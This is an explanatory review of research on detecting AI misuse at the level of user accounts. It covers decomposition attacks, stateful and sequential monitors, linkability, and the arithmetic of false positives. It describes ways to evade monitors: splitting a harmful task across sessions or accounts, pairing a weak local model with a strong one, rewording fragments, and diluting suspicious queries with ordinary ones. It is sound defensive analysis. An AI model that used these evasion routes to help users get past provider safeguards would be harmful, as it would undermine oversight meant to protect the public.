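# Detecting harmful users of AI models before they finish a harmful task, and the assumption that queries can be traced to one user

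## What it means to judge a user instead of a prompt

User-level detection is a method for finding people who misuse AI models. The provider, the company that runs the model and sees the queries, judges an account by all of its queries together, across separate sessions. Most safeguards instead judge a single prompt (the text a user submits) or a single conversation. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse plainly harmful requests and also run classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. User-level detection aims to catch people who get past both because they never make a plainly harmful request.

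In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) count a defender as successful only if it flags an attacker before the attacker can complete a harmful task. (The paper first appeared in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.) A flag that comes even one query too late is a failure, because the attacker already has the answers and a ban does not take them back. The method also requires the provider to trace all the queries to a single user, even when they arrive in different sessions. The paper's experiments assume the provider can do this, though the paper acknowledges that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts.

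### Splitting a task into harmless requests

The usual way to avoid a plainly harmful request is decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Suppose a man wants to know a colleague's age, which she keeps to herself. He asks what year she finished school, whether she ever skipped or repeated a year, and when the office celebrates her birthday. People often ask these questions for other reasons, and few would mind answering them, but together the answers give her approximate date of birth.

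Two papers from 2024 turned this idea into experiments on language models. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguished an attacker who wants to force a forbidden output from one who only wants to learn something, and who does not care whether any single output breaks a rule. They had a small model break a dangerous question into "dual-intent" sub-questions, put these to a larger and better-guarded model, and combine the replies. To measure what the attacker gained, they compared the probability p that the small model gave to the correct answer before and after the exchange:

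leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

The first factor keeps the score low for trivial gains. A rise in confidence from 10% to 90% scores about 1.98 in natural logarithms, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, also ninefold, scores about 0.02. On biology questions, one attacking model averaged 0.95 with decomposition and 0.43 with a common jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into answering what it should refuse). Decomposition also set off the safety filter less often, 0.34 times per attack against 1.15. A second attacking model showed the same advantage, though the first model's gap on chemistry questions was small enough to be chance.

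*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested a different division of labour, in which the attacker gave the difficult but innocent part of a task to a strong model and the easy but malicious part to a weak, freely downloadable one. In one test, the attacker tried to produce working code with a deliberate security hole. Llama 2 70B succeeded in about 3% of cases at best and Claude 3 Opus in none, but the two together succeeded in 43%. GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact rates may be off, but grading error is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

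That experiment also shows a limit of user-level detection. The strong model's provider would have seen only an ordinary programming request, because the malicious step took place on the attacker's own machine. Linking such a request to the user's other requests reveals little. The method can help only when the harmless-looking requests form a recognisable pattern together.

A classifier of single prompts, however good, cannot tell an attacker from an innocent user when both submit the same text. Its only input is the text, so both users get the same verdict, or the same odds if the rule involves chance. At best it can estimate what share of the people who send that text are attackers. If the share is one in a thousand, blocking the prompt stops 999 other people for every attacker. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better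 classification of the current request alone cannot remove this ambiguity. Glukhov and colleagues had already proved a related result, that any defence that guarantees a cap on how much dangerous information leaks must also make the model less useful to harmless users.

This argument assumes that an attacker's fragments are indistinguishable from ordinary questions. In practice they often differ a little, and a prompt classifier that Brown and colleagues trained on such fragments did clearly better than guessing. But an attacker can reword a fragment until the difference is gone, and then a detector can distinguish the attacker from an ordinary user only by looking at the surrounding queries.

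### Four units of judgement

Designers choose how much context a monitor examines, and the research uses four levels: a single prompt, a conversation, an account or a group of accounts.

A monitor that judges each prompt, or each prompt with its answer, needs no memory and can act immediately. Judging a whole conversation adds context, which matters even when a user hasn't deliberately split up a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can make the user's intent clear, though typically no single message does.

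A new conversation removes that context. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much this helps an attacker. They took two harmful tasks, already divided into parts, and gave them to nine models with every part in one prompt, one part per turn within a conversation, or one part per fresh conversation. They counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the required components. The average success rates were 18.7%, 26% and 37.4%, respectively, though splitting the task made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. These results reflect weaker refusals by the models themselves, but a monitor limited to one conversation works from the same partial text.

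Judging the account means putting those conversations back together. This takes a stateful monitor, which uses earlier queries to judge the current one. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's model Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or may be running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Each click scores close to zero for harm, so adding up the scores would miss the fraud, which is visible only in the pattern of clicks. The paper's system therefore writes a short summary of each interaction and then summarises the summaries, usually for one user at a time. OpenAI similarly combines safety signals from several conversations in what it calls "safety context". Providers also mostly act on accounts rather than single prompts, and Anthropic banned 11.4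 million accounts in the first half of 2026.

An attacker with several accounts can defeat this too. In the analogy, the man sends three friends to ask one question each. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, argue that a monitor that scores one transcript at a time cannot catch harm visible only across accounts, and they judge the group of accounts instead. Their monitor gathers transcripts with similar content and, when enough suspicion builds up, has a language model judge them together. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across many users and has found coordinated misuse that was not visible in any single conversation.

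Judging larger units catches more harmful activity, but it also groups together more unrelated people. Three people who ask about a colleague's schooling and birthday may be working for the same man, or they may be a recruiter, an old classmate and someone ordering a birthday cake.

### Linking queries without knowing a name

Any judgment that draws on more than one conversation depends on linkability, the ability to tell that two queries come from the same user. Computer security distinguishes linkability from identification, which means knowing who the user is. *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* (2017) reports that the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 treats a service as unlinkable if a user can use it multiple times without others being able to link those uses. The paper analyses anonymity as a separate property.

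A provider can have linkability without identification. Many people reach a model through another company's app, and Anthropic invites the developers of such apps to send an ID for each user, which they should first cryptographically hash. A hash converts the same ID to the same string of characters every time, but the string is hard to convert back. Anthropic can then see that forty queries came from the same person without learning the person's name. A stateful monitor needs only a stable identifier like this string, meaning a label that stays the same for one user across sessions.

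The reverse can also happen. If a hundred employees share one company login, the provider knows which customer is paying but cannot tell whether two queries came from the same employee.

Sun and colleagues formalize this mismatch by distinguishing a linkable group, the set of requests that a provider can associate with one another, from the set of requests whose answers reach the same person or people. An attacker with five accounts creates five linkable groups, each with a fifth of the evidence, which lets attacks through. A family sharing one subscription creates a single group, and combining the father's questions about pesticides with the daughter's chemistry homework creates unwarranted suspicion. Knowing users' names doesn't fix either error by itself, although checking names can make extra accounts harder to open.

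### What the detection measures count

Four measures recur in the evidence. Recall is the share of real attackers that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless users that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. A detector usually produces a score, and the provider picks a threshold above which to flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

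Precision depends on something that the other three leave out, namely how common attackers are:

precision = (recall × share of attackers) / (recall × share of attackers + false positive rate × share of harmless users)

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 90 attackers and 9,999 of the other 999,900 users. Of these 10,089 flags, 90 are correct, a precision of about 0.9%, so a reviewer would have to check about 112 flagged accounts for each attacker found. The table keeps recall at 90% and changes only the false positive rate.

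| False positive rate (users) | Attackers flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

For half of its flags to be correct, then, the detector can wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless users. If attackers were ten times rarer, that limit would fall to about one in 110,000.

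A high AUC doesn't show that most of a detector's flags are correct. Any detector with 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate has an AUC of at least 0.89, yet in this example more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. AUC also gives weight to thresholds that no provider could use in practice. For this reason, Brown and colleagues also reported precision against recall in their 2025 benchmark, and varied the proportion of harmful prompts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) notes that misuse is much rarer in the world than in benchmarks built to study it, and so reports recall at a fixed false positive rate. It caps that rate at 10%, which is workable for comparing monitors but corresponds to the top row of the table.

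Their 10% refers to recorded transcripts, however, while the table counts users. Published rates differ in what they count. Brown and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on groups of accounts, count harmless conversations in which the monitor refused a request, and Sun and colleagues count individual harmless requests. Even a low error rate per conversation can add up to a large chance of wrongly flagging a user over the life of an account. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand and its errors are independent, someone who holds 200 harmless conversations has about an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag.

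### What the evidence has to answer

The condition that Brown and colleagues stated in 2025 raises the most basic question, which is whether the provider can link the queries. An experiment that gives the monitor a complete and correctly labelled history shows what is possible once the queries have been linked, but not how often linking succeeds against someone trying to prevent it.

Ordinary recall doesn't measure whether a flag comes in time, because it counts a flag raised after the attacker has finished the same as an earlier one. Pramod and colleagues therefore divide recall into flags that come too early, in time and too late. Other researchers report time to detection, the number of harmful steps an attacker completes before the flag. But a monitor that acts on the first faint sign has less evidence to tell attackers from everyone else.

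Whether the burden on everyone else is acceptable depends as much on what happens after a flag as on how many flags there are. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so a harmless person who is wrongly flagged may lose some useful answers. Sumers and colleagues describe human reviewers who confirm a violation before Anthropic takes action, which protects the user from a mistaken ban but means that a stranger reads the conversations. With 9,999 wrong flags for every 90 right ones, a provider might be able to justify a closer automated look at each flagged account, but it would find banning them all much harder to justify.

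## Experiments in which every query is known to come from one account

### The precedent in image classifiers

Researchers first built stateful monitors to protect programs that classify images. An attacker can fool such a program with an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that a person would barely notice, but enough that the program misclassifies it. An attacker who can see only the program's answers has to find one by trial and error, often submitting thousands of slightly different versions of the same picture. A monitor can detect the attack only by looking at these queries together.

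Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, stored each account's recent queries and compared every new image with the 50 most similar ones. If the new image was too similar to them, the provider would close the account. The researchers chose a threshold that only 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger. Both attacks they tried still succeeded every time, but triggered the monitor an average of 288 and 6,377 times, and the attacker would have needed a new account each time. The monitor detected the attacks once every 51 queries, which is about as fast as possible for a monitor that needs 50 earlier images.

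The monitor therefore made attacks more expensive, by an amount that depended on the price of an account, but didn't prevent them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumed that attackers have plenty of accounts and compared each image with recent queries from all users. For speed, the system reduced each image to a fingerprint, a small set of hashes that hardly changes when the image changes slightly. It detected most kinds of attack within two to six queries, and rejecting the matching queries reduced the attackers' success rate to 0%.

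Those results did not hold against attackers who adjusted their queries according to what the defence rejected. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested such attackers against four defences, including the two above. The best of these attacks raised the success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% on several image collections.

Monitoring language models is even harder. Someone attacking an image classifier has to submit near-identical images, which ordinary users rarely do, so the monitor can look for similar queries. The parts of a decomposed task may not resemble each other at all. The questions about a colleague's schooling and her birthday share hardly any words, so a monitor would have to infer what the user could learn by combining the answers.

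### A weak model helped by a strong one

In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested stateful monitors on individual users of language models. Their attacker has moderate expertise and uses two models. The weak model runs on the attacker's own computer and will answer any query, but it lacks the knowledge to complete the harmful task. The strong model, which runs on the provider's servers, has that knowledge but refuses the task. As in the attack by Glukhov and colleagues, the weak model splits up the task and combines the strong model's answers.

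The provider wins if it flags the attacker in time or if the task fails. It must also keep the model useful for everyone else, so it can't block every query.

What matters in this contest is how much the strong model adds. The paper calls this misuse uplift:

misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

The subtraction excludes harm that the attacker could have done with their own model anyway, which a provider cannot prevent. Existing tests were poorly suited to measuring the difference. Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model, could complete more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge close to hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing, so an attacker had no reason to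 split them up.

Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more dangerous. In one published example, a question about what a known piece of malware can do became a question about building malware and hiding it. They then kept a question only if it passed three filters:

1. Several strong models that do not refuse agreed on the answer.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer.
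3. The weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

Fifty biology questions remained, about 1% or less of the candidates. The paper's main text gives the starting number as 4,800, while the three rounds listed in its appendix add up to 7,500. A smaller set has 15 cybersecurity questions.

The questions do seem to test ability in biology. Across ten models, scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for scores on the WMDP biology questions. But the "correct" answer is whatever the strong models agreed on, so an error they all share would be scored as correct. And completing a "harmful task" here means picking the right option in a multiple-choice question, which is very different from making a pathogen.

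### How much the attacker gained

When asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% of the biology questions correctly. Decomposition attacks that used GPT-5 got 45% to 51% right.

The jump overstates how much GPT-5 helped. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, and GPT-5 scored below that only because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Uplift is defined by comparison with the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B. In a control experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered the sub-questions itself and combined the results, with the sub-questions written either by Qwen2.5-7B or by a specially trained copy of it. It scored between 28% and 33%, so GPT-5's answers added somewhere between 12 and 23 percentage points. This baseline is low partly because the researchers had removed the questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer reliably.

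Other models were more vulnerable. Decomposition reached 69% against OpenAI's o3, compared with 57% for the best of four jailbreaks. Against the smaller o3-mini, decomposition reached 81%, but a jailbreak did slightly better, at 86%. Splitting up the task seems to help attackers mainly when the model is good at refusing. The cybersecurity results are consistent with this, because models refused fewer of those questions to begin with and the uplift was smaller.

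A further experiment supports the explanation that the attack's advantage comes from avoiding refusals, not from the extra computation. With GPT-4.1 as the strong model, the attack became more accurate as the number of sub-questions grew. But splitting up WMDP questions, which the model would answer directly, made the results worse.

The uplift also depends heavily on which model the attacker already has. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger free models in the attacker's role, using six sub-questions per task:

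| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Qwen3-235B gained nothing measurable from GPT-5. The large gains for Llama and Kimi are partly misleading, because these models refused some of the questions when working alone, and an attacker can cheaply retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. If free models keep improving faster than the models behind a provider's safeguards, providers will be able to monitor a smaller share of the harm. The gap between free models and providers' models could also widen again, because stronger models have since replaced the paper's newest targets, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which both date from 2025.

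### Judging the fragments one at a time

To test prompt-level detection, the researchers needed harmless prompts that resembled the attacker's. They had Qwen2.5-7B also split WMDP questions into sub-questions, which they labelled harmless because leading models answer WMDP questions anyway. They labelled every sub-question from the refused questions harmful.

They gave the fragments and the jailbreak prompts to Llama Guard 3, a free classifier from Meta. Its AUC was only 0.60 on the fragments, compared with 0.71 on the jailbreak prompts. They then gave the defender an advantage by training the classifier on a fifth of the prompts, which the same attack had produced. This raised the AUC to 0.76 for fragments and 0.89 for jailbreaks. Even after this training, the classifier ranked a harmful fragment above a harmless one only about three times in four.

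### Two monitors that read an account's history

The simpler of the two user-level monitors is a rolling window. A model reads the account's latest queries, as many as fit in its context (the amount of text it can take in at once), and decides whether the user is harmful. The researchers assumed that about 30 queries would fit. The monitor worked well when a large share of the queries were harmful. But each new query pushes out the oldest one, so an attacker who spaces harmful queries far apart may never have more than one or two of them in the window.

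The alternative is a buffer that keeps the most suspicious queries instead of the most recent:

1. The trained version of Llama Guard gives every query a score for harmfulness.
2. The monitor keeps the 30 highest-scoring queries from the account's whole history, or all of them if there are fewer than 30.
3. When a new query arrives, a second model, the judge, reads the stored queries from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user is harmful.
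4. If the judge says yes, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

As a rough calculation, suppose an account has made 400 queries and 40 of them, evenly spread, are harmful. The latest 30 will include about three harmful ones. If the scores of harmful and harmless queries follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.76 would put about 11 harmful queries in the top 30, which gives the judge much more evidence. But if only 4 of the 400 are harmful, the buffer will hold about one, which is too few to show a pattern.

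The same selection can also make harmless users look suspicious. The judge receives only the 30 worst-looking queries from a user who may have sent 400, so a long harmless history can look worse than a short one. The buffer helps only if harmful fragments score higher, on average, than most harmless queries, which Brown and colleagues state as an assumption. If an attacker rewords the fragments until they score the same as harmless queries, the buffer is no better than a random sample of the account's history.

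To test the buffer, the researchers simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 queries. With the trained Llama Guard as judge, AUC rose only from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for user histories. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but better at judging histories, which the paper attributes to its better use of context. This is the paper's best evidence that looking at the whole account helps. The comparison is a little uneven because the lower figures measure how well the judge ranks prompts and the higher ones how well it ranks users, and a user with several harmful queries gives the judge more evidence to detect.

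The paper also reports precision for the detection of decomposition attacks, at thresholds that catch 90% and 99% of the harmful cases:

| Share of harmful prompts | Prompt-level, 90% recall | Buffer, 90% recall | Prompt-level, 99% recall | Buffer, 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% | 10.0% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% | 0.3% | 17.2% |
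| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Even with the buffer, 81% to 88% of flags fell on harmless users. The paper labels these percentages false positive rates, but each is exactly one minus the precision. A provider would also want to know the share of harmless users who get flagged.

That second number depends on what share of the simulated users were harmful, which the paper doesn't give. The share can't have been half, because then even a monitor that flagged everyone would be right half the time. If one in ten users was harmful, the buffer at 90% recall flagged between 43% and 67% of harmless users. If one in a hundred was, it flagged about 4% to 6%. Even 4% would be a lot for a real provider. With 100 attackers among a million users, the provider would flag about 40,000 harmless people to catch 90 attackers.

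Brown and colleagues conclude from the table that the buffer dramatically outperforms prompt-level detection, because the buffer's precision holds up when harmful prompts are rare. This conclusion is open to doubt because the two precision figures appear to be calculated differently. Prompt-level precision seems to be calculated over prompts, since it falls along with the share of harmful prompts, while the buffer's precision is calculated over users. If the mix of harmful and harmless users stayed the same from row to row, there was much less reason for the buffer's precision to fall.

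The bottom row is odder, because with at most 400 queries per history and one harmful prompt in 4,000, more than nine in ten "harmful" users would not have asked anything harmful yet. No monitor could find 90% of them without also flagging nearly every harmless user. Either this test used much longer histories than the main experiment, or a precision of 17% is roughly what flagging everyone would give. The paper doesn't give the history lengths for this table, so the table's steady precision is weak evidence that the buffer works when harmful queries are rare.

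The precision-recall curves in the main experiment are less favourable, and the paper acknowledges that harmless queries mixed into a history can still raise false positives considerably for every classifier it considers. It does not test attackers who adapt to the buffer in other ways. The image defences did poorly against attacks that Feng and colleagues designed specifically for them, so the AUC of 0.86 is probably closer to an upper limit than to what a provider should expect against a skilled attacker.

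### Who the simulated users were

The tests used simulated users, not real people's histories. The researchers first decided whether each user was harmful or harmless, then drew that user's queries at random. Harmless users got only harmless queries, while each query given to a harmful user had a fixed probability of being harmful.

Real attackers behave differently, in some ways that would help a monitor. Someone working on a single project asks questions that share a subject and build on earlier answers. A judge could detect this progression, but drawing queries at random removes it. Real attackers also make mistakes, such as asking a question too directly and then rewording it after a refusal.

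The harmless users are more unusual, because all their queries derive from WMDP, whose questions are deliberately close to dangerous knowledge. Most people who use a language model want help with things like emails or recipes and should be much easier for a monitor to clear, so the test is too pessimistic about them. It is more realistic for virology students and security researchers, who often ask about dangerous subjects and are the people a provider is most likely to flag by mistake.

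The labels are also a problem, because each fragment inherits its label from the question it came from, regardless of its own content. An ordinary textbook question counts as harmful if it came from a refused question, and a more revealing one counts as harmless if it came from WMDP. No classifier could label all of these correctly from single prompts, so the labelling accounts for part of the poor prompt-level result. The AUC of 0.76 is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of how good the classifier is.

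The test may also have been too easy for the classifier. GPT-4.1 had rewritten only the refused questions, so traces of its style might have carried over into the fragments. All the harmful biology fragments came from only 50 questions. If the researchers split the data by prompt, as their description suggests, the classifier could have been trained on some fragments of a question and tested on the rest. In either case, it would have learned to recognise features of the dataset as well as misuse. Any such advantage would extend to the buffer, because the same classifier chooses what is passed to the judge.

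Perhaps the most generous assumption is that each simulated attacker has one account. This may not hold for the paper's own example of real misuse, a scheme reported by OpenAI to obtain remote jobs with false identities. Brown and colleagues suspect that the people behind it spread their queries over several accounts or regions. In their 2026 work, Brown and colleagues turned to attacks divided in this way.

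### Whether the flag would come in time

Although the paper defines success as flagging an attacker in time, its experiments don't measure timing. The researchers drew a history of some length, filled the buffer from it and ran the judge on the buffer. They did not report how many harmful queries the attacker had made when the judge first returned a positive verdict, or whether the attacker had finished by then.

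A history of 400 queries with one harmful query in ten contains 40 harmful queries. The attacks in the paper used up to 12 sub-questions per task, so 40 are enough for three complete tasks. If the judge calls this user harmful, that counts as a correct detection, even though the attacker may already have everything needed for all three. At the same rate, an attacker would finish a 12-part task after about 120 queries and a three-part task after about 30. Many of the simulated histories could therefore have contained a finished task before the judge saw them.

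The earlier work on images measured this more strictly. Chen and colleagues counted how often their monitor caught an attack before it succeeded, and Li and colleagues defined their detection rate as the share of attacks caught before the attacker obtained an adversarial example. An image attack clearly succeeds when the program gives the wrong label, but it is less clear when an attack using decomposed questions has succeeded. More sub-questions made these attacks more accurate, so an attacker blocked after eight of twelve answers may still guess better than without them.

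The buffer's design would allow a provider to intervene before a harmful task is finished, since the buffer can update after every query and the provider can refuse the next one. To test this, an experiment could feed each history to the monitor one query at a time and count the harmful steps before the first flag, as later experiments on detection time do.

Such a test would probably also show more false positives. A harmless user with 400 queries would face up to 400 verdicts instead of one, and a single mistaken verdict is enough to lose access. Because the buffer changes little from one query to the next, the verdicts would be correlated, and the risk would grow much more slowly than the number of queries. But the published precision applies to one verdict per history, and a provider that checks continuously should expect lower precision at the same threshold. Raising the threshold would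 protect more harmless users, but it would also delay flagging an attacker, who needs only 12 harmful queries to finish a 12-part task.

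## How early a harmful task can be recognised

An attacker who needs 12 answers to finish a task gives the provider at most 12 harmful queries to judge by. To stop the task, the provider has to flag the attacker before giving the last answer. If the evidence isn't strong enough to justify a flag by then, no monitor can stop the task unless the provider accepts more wrong flags.

Recall doesn't measure how early a monitor flags an attacker. Suppose two monitors watch the same 100 attackers, each of whom needs 12 answers to finish a harmful task, and both monitors eventually flag 90 of them, for a recall of 90%. One usually flags an attacker at the eighth harmful query and the other at the twentieth, so the second rarely stops an attacker from finishing a first task.

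Time to detection measures how early a monitor flags an attacker by counting the harmful steps before the flag. It can mislead if researchers average it over flagged attackers only, because a monitor that catches a few clumsy attackers immediately and misses the rest would look fast. The most useful figure is the share of all attackers whom the monitor flags before they finish.

Delays in the provider's own process also make it harder to stop a task in time. A monitor that checks each answer before the user receives it can withhold the twelfth answer, but one that runs overnight is too late if the attacker finishes in an afternoon.

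### How evidence adds up

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to test a hypothesis on evidence that arrives piece by piece, stopping as soon as there is enough. Applied to a user's queries, his sequential test gives each query a score called the log-likelihood ratio:

evidence from a query = ln( probability that an attacker sends it / probability that a harmless user sends it )

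A query that is twice as common among attackers as among harmless users adds about 0.7 to the user's total. A query that is half as common subtracts the same amount. The monitor flags the user when the total reaches an upper threshold and clears the user when it falls to a lower one:

upper threshold = ln( recall / false positive rate )

lower threshold = ln( (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate) )

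For 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 users, the upper threshold is ln(9,000), or about 9.1, and the lower one is about −2.3. Nine in ten attackers end at the upper threshold and one in ten at the lower, so their average final total is 0.9 × 9.1 − 0.1 × 2.3, or about 8. Dividing this by the average evidence per query gives the average length of the test, which is about 16 queries if each of the attacker's queries adds 0.5 on average and about 8 if each adds 1.

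The decomposed tasks in the experiments by Brown and colleagues took 6 to 12 queries. At 0.5 per query, the typical attacker would finish before being flagged. At 1 per query, the flag would usually come before the end of a 12-part task but not a 6-part one.

The provider can flag sooner by tolerating more wrong flags. The table keeps recall at 90%:

| False positive rate (users) | Upper threshold | Average queries at 0.5 each | Average queries at 1 each | Wrong flags per million harmless users |
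|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.8 | 12 | 6 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1 | 16 | 8 | 100 |

At 0.5 per query, cutting wrong flags tenfold takes about four more queries, a third of a 12-part task. With 100 attackers among a million users, close to half of the flags are correct only in the bottom row of the table.

These numbers are illustrative, but 0.5 is plausible. The classifier that Brown and colleagues trained on decomposed questions had an AUC of 0.76, which corresponds to an average of 0.5 per harmful prompt if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, an average of 1 would require an AUC of about 0.84. Their untrained classifier, with an AUC of 0.60, would average about 0.06, and the test would need more than 120 queries.

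The calculation also assumes that queries are independent, meaning that among users of the same kind, one query does not help to predict the next. Real queries violate this assumption, which can make a monitor overestimate or underestimate the evidence. A chemistry student who asks one question about solvents will probably ask several more, and a monitor that counts each as new evidence will flag her too readily. The questions about a colleague's schooling and birthday each mean little but are suspicious together, so adding up their separate scores would underestimate the evidence. This is a reason to have a language model read the queries together.

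Ordinary queries can also offset suspicious ones. If each harmful query adds 0.5 to a user's score and each ordinary one subtracts 0.05, an attacker who sends nine ordinary queries for every harmful one raises the score by only 0.05 per ten queries. The attacker could then send about 160 harmful queries before the test ended. A monitor designed for mixed histories would be slowed less, but it would still need more than the 16 queries required when every query is harmful.

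A provider would probably not clear anyone for good, since a cleared user could start a harmful task the next day. Without the lower threshold, the averages rise slightly, to about 18 and 9 queries, but the false positive rate stays near 1 in 10,000 no matter how long the account exists, provided the probabilities are right. A provider can therefore check users repeatedly without accumulating wrong flags, but only if the threshold covers the whole history rather than a single verdict.

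### Rereading the conversation at every request

The most optimistic results for a single visible history come from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks for question answering, image generation and AI agents (models that carry out multi-step jobs with tools such as email). Each task has a version split into harmless-looking requests, and these versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

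The paper's monitor is a small language model with carefully written instructions. At each new request, it rereads the requests so far and estimates how likely they are, taken together, to serve a harmful goal. The best version reached a defence success rate of 93%, better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and latency by 50%. The paper calls the defence "surprisingly easy" and reports that the monitors stayed robust when the researchers inserted many random tasks and used automated methods to search for weaknesses.

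Pramod and colleagues explain that DecomposedHarm credits a flag only if it comes at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. A flag on the opening request, which may be an ordinary web search, earns the same credit as a flag on the last request that counts. A monitor that flags readily from the start therefore loses no points on the harmful tasks. It is penalised only on the harmless tasks, so its score depends on how closely those resemble an attack.

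### Catching the answer that completes the task

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter target. It defines the completing turn as the first exchange after which the conversation contains enough information for a capable person to carry out the harmful goal. The paper's monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far and the model's next answer, then passes or blocks that answer before the user receives it. It needs the answer because the same question can lead to a safe, general reply or to one that supplies harmful details.

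To train and test TurnGate, the researchers ran an automated attacker against commercial models. The attacker pursued 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, changing its approach whenever the model refused or gave a useless answer. A judge model marked the point at which each conversation had revealed enough for the harmful goal. For comparison, they also generated conversations from 400 harmless goals that used the same technical vocabulary. Each goal had 20 conversations, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations.

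A small model, Qwen3-4B, was first trained to judge whether each answer should be let through. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good decisions, and the rewards depended on timing. The model earned the highest reward for blocking the answer that would complete the harmful task. It was penalised for blocking too early, letting that answer through or interrupting a harmless conversation.

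The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on conversations based on goals that the researchers excluded from training. "Missed" means the attacker received the answer that completed the harmful task.

| Monitor | Blocked at the completing answer | Blocked earlier | Missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41% | 41% | 18% | 17% |
| Same small model, trained only on whole-conversation labels | 28% | 63% | 9% | 39% |
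| Sequential monitor, run on GPT-5.2 | 29% | 30% | 41% | 35% |
| Sequential monitor, run on Qwen3-4B | 8% | 9% | 83% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 asked to judge each exchange in context | 14% | 7% | 79% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The second row shows most clearly the trade-off between stopping attackers early and blocking harmless conversations. The detector trained on whole conversations let half as many attackers finish as TurnGate did, but it blocked more than twice as many harmless conversations. A provider that cared only about stopping attackers would prefer that detector. TurnGate is better if the provider also has to keep its AI model useful for chemists and security staff.

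The sequential monitors in the table follow the design of Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, and they did much worse here than on DecomposedHarm. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Shen and colleagues gave the monitors plain instructions and a fixed cut-off, and chose harmless conversations that looked dangerous. Even so, defence is not easy if a monitor misses 41% of attacks while blocking 35% of harmless conversations. The earlier optimism seems to depend heavily on the test material.

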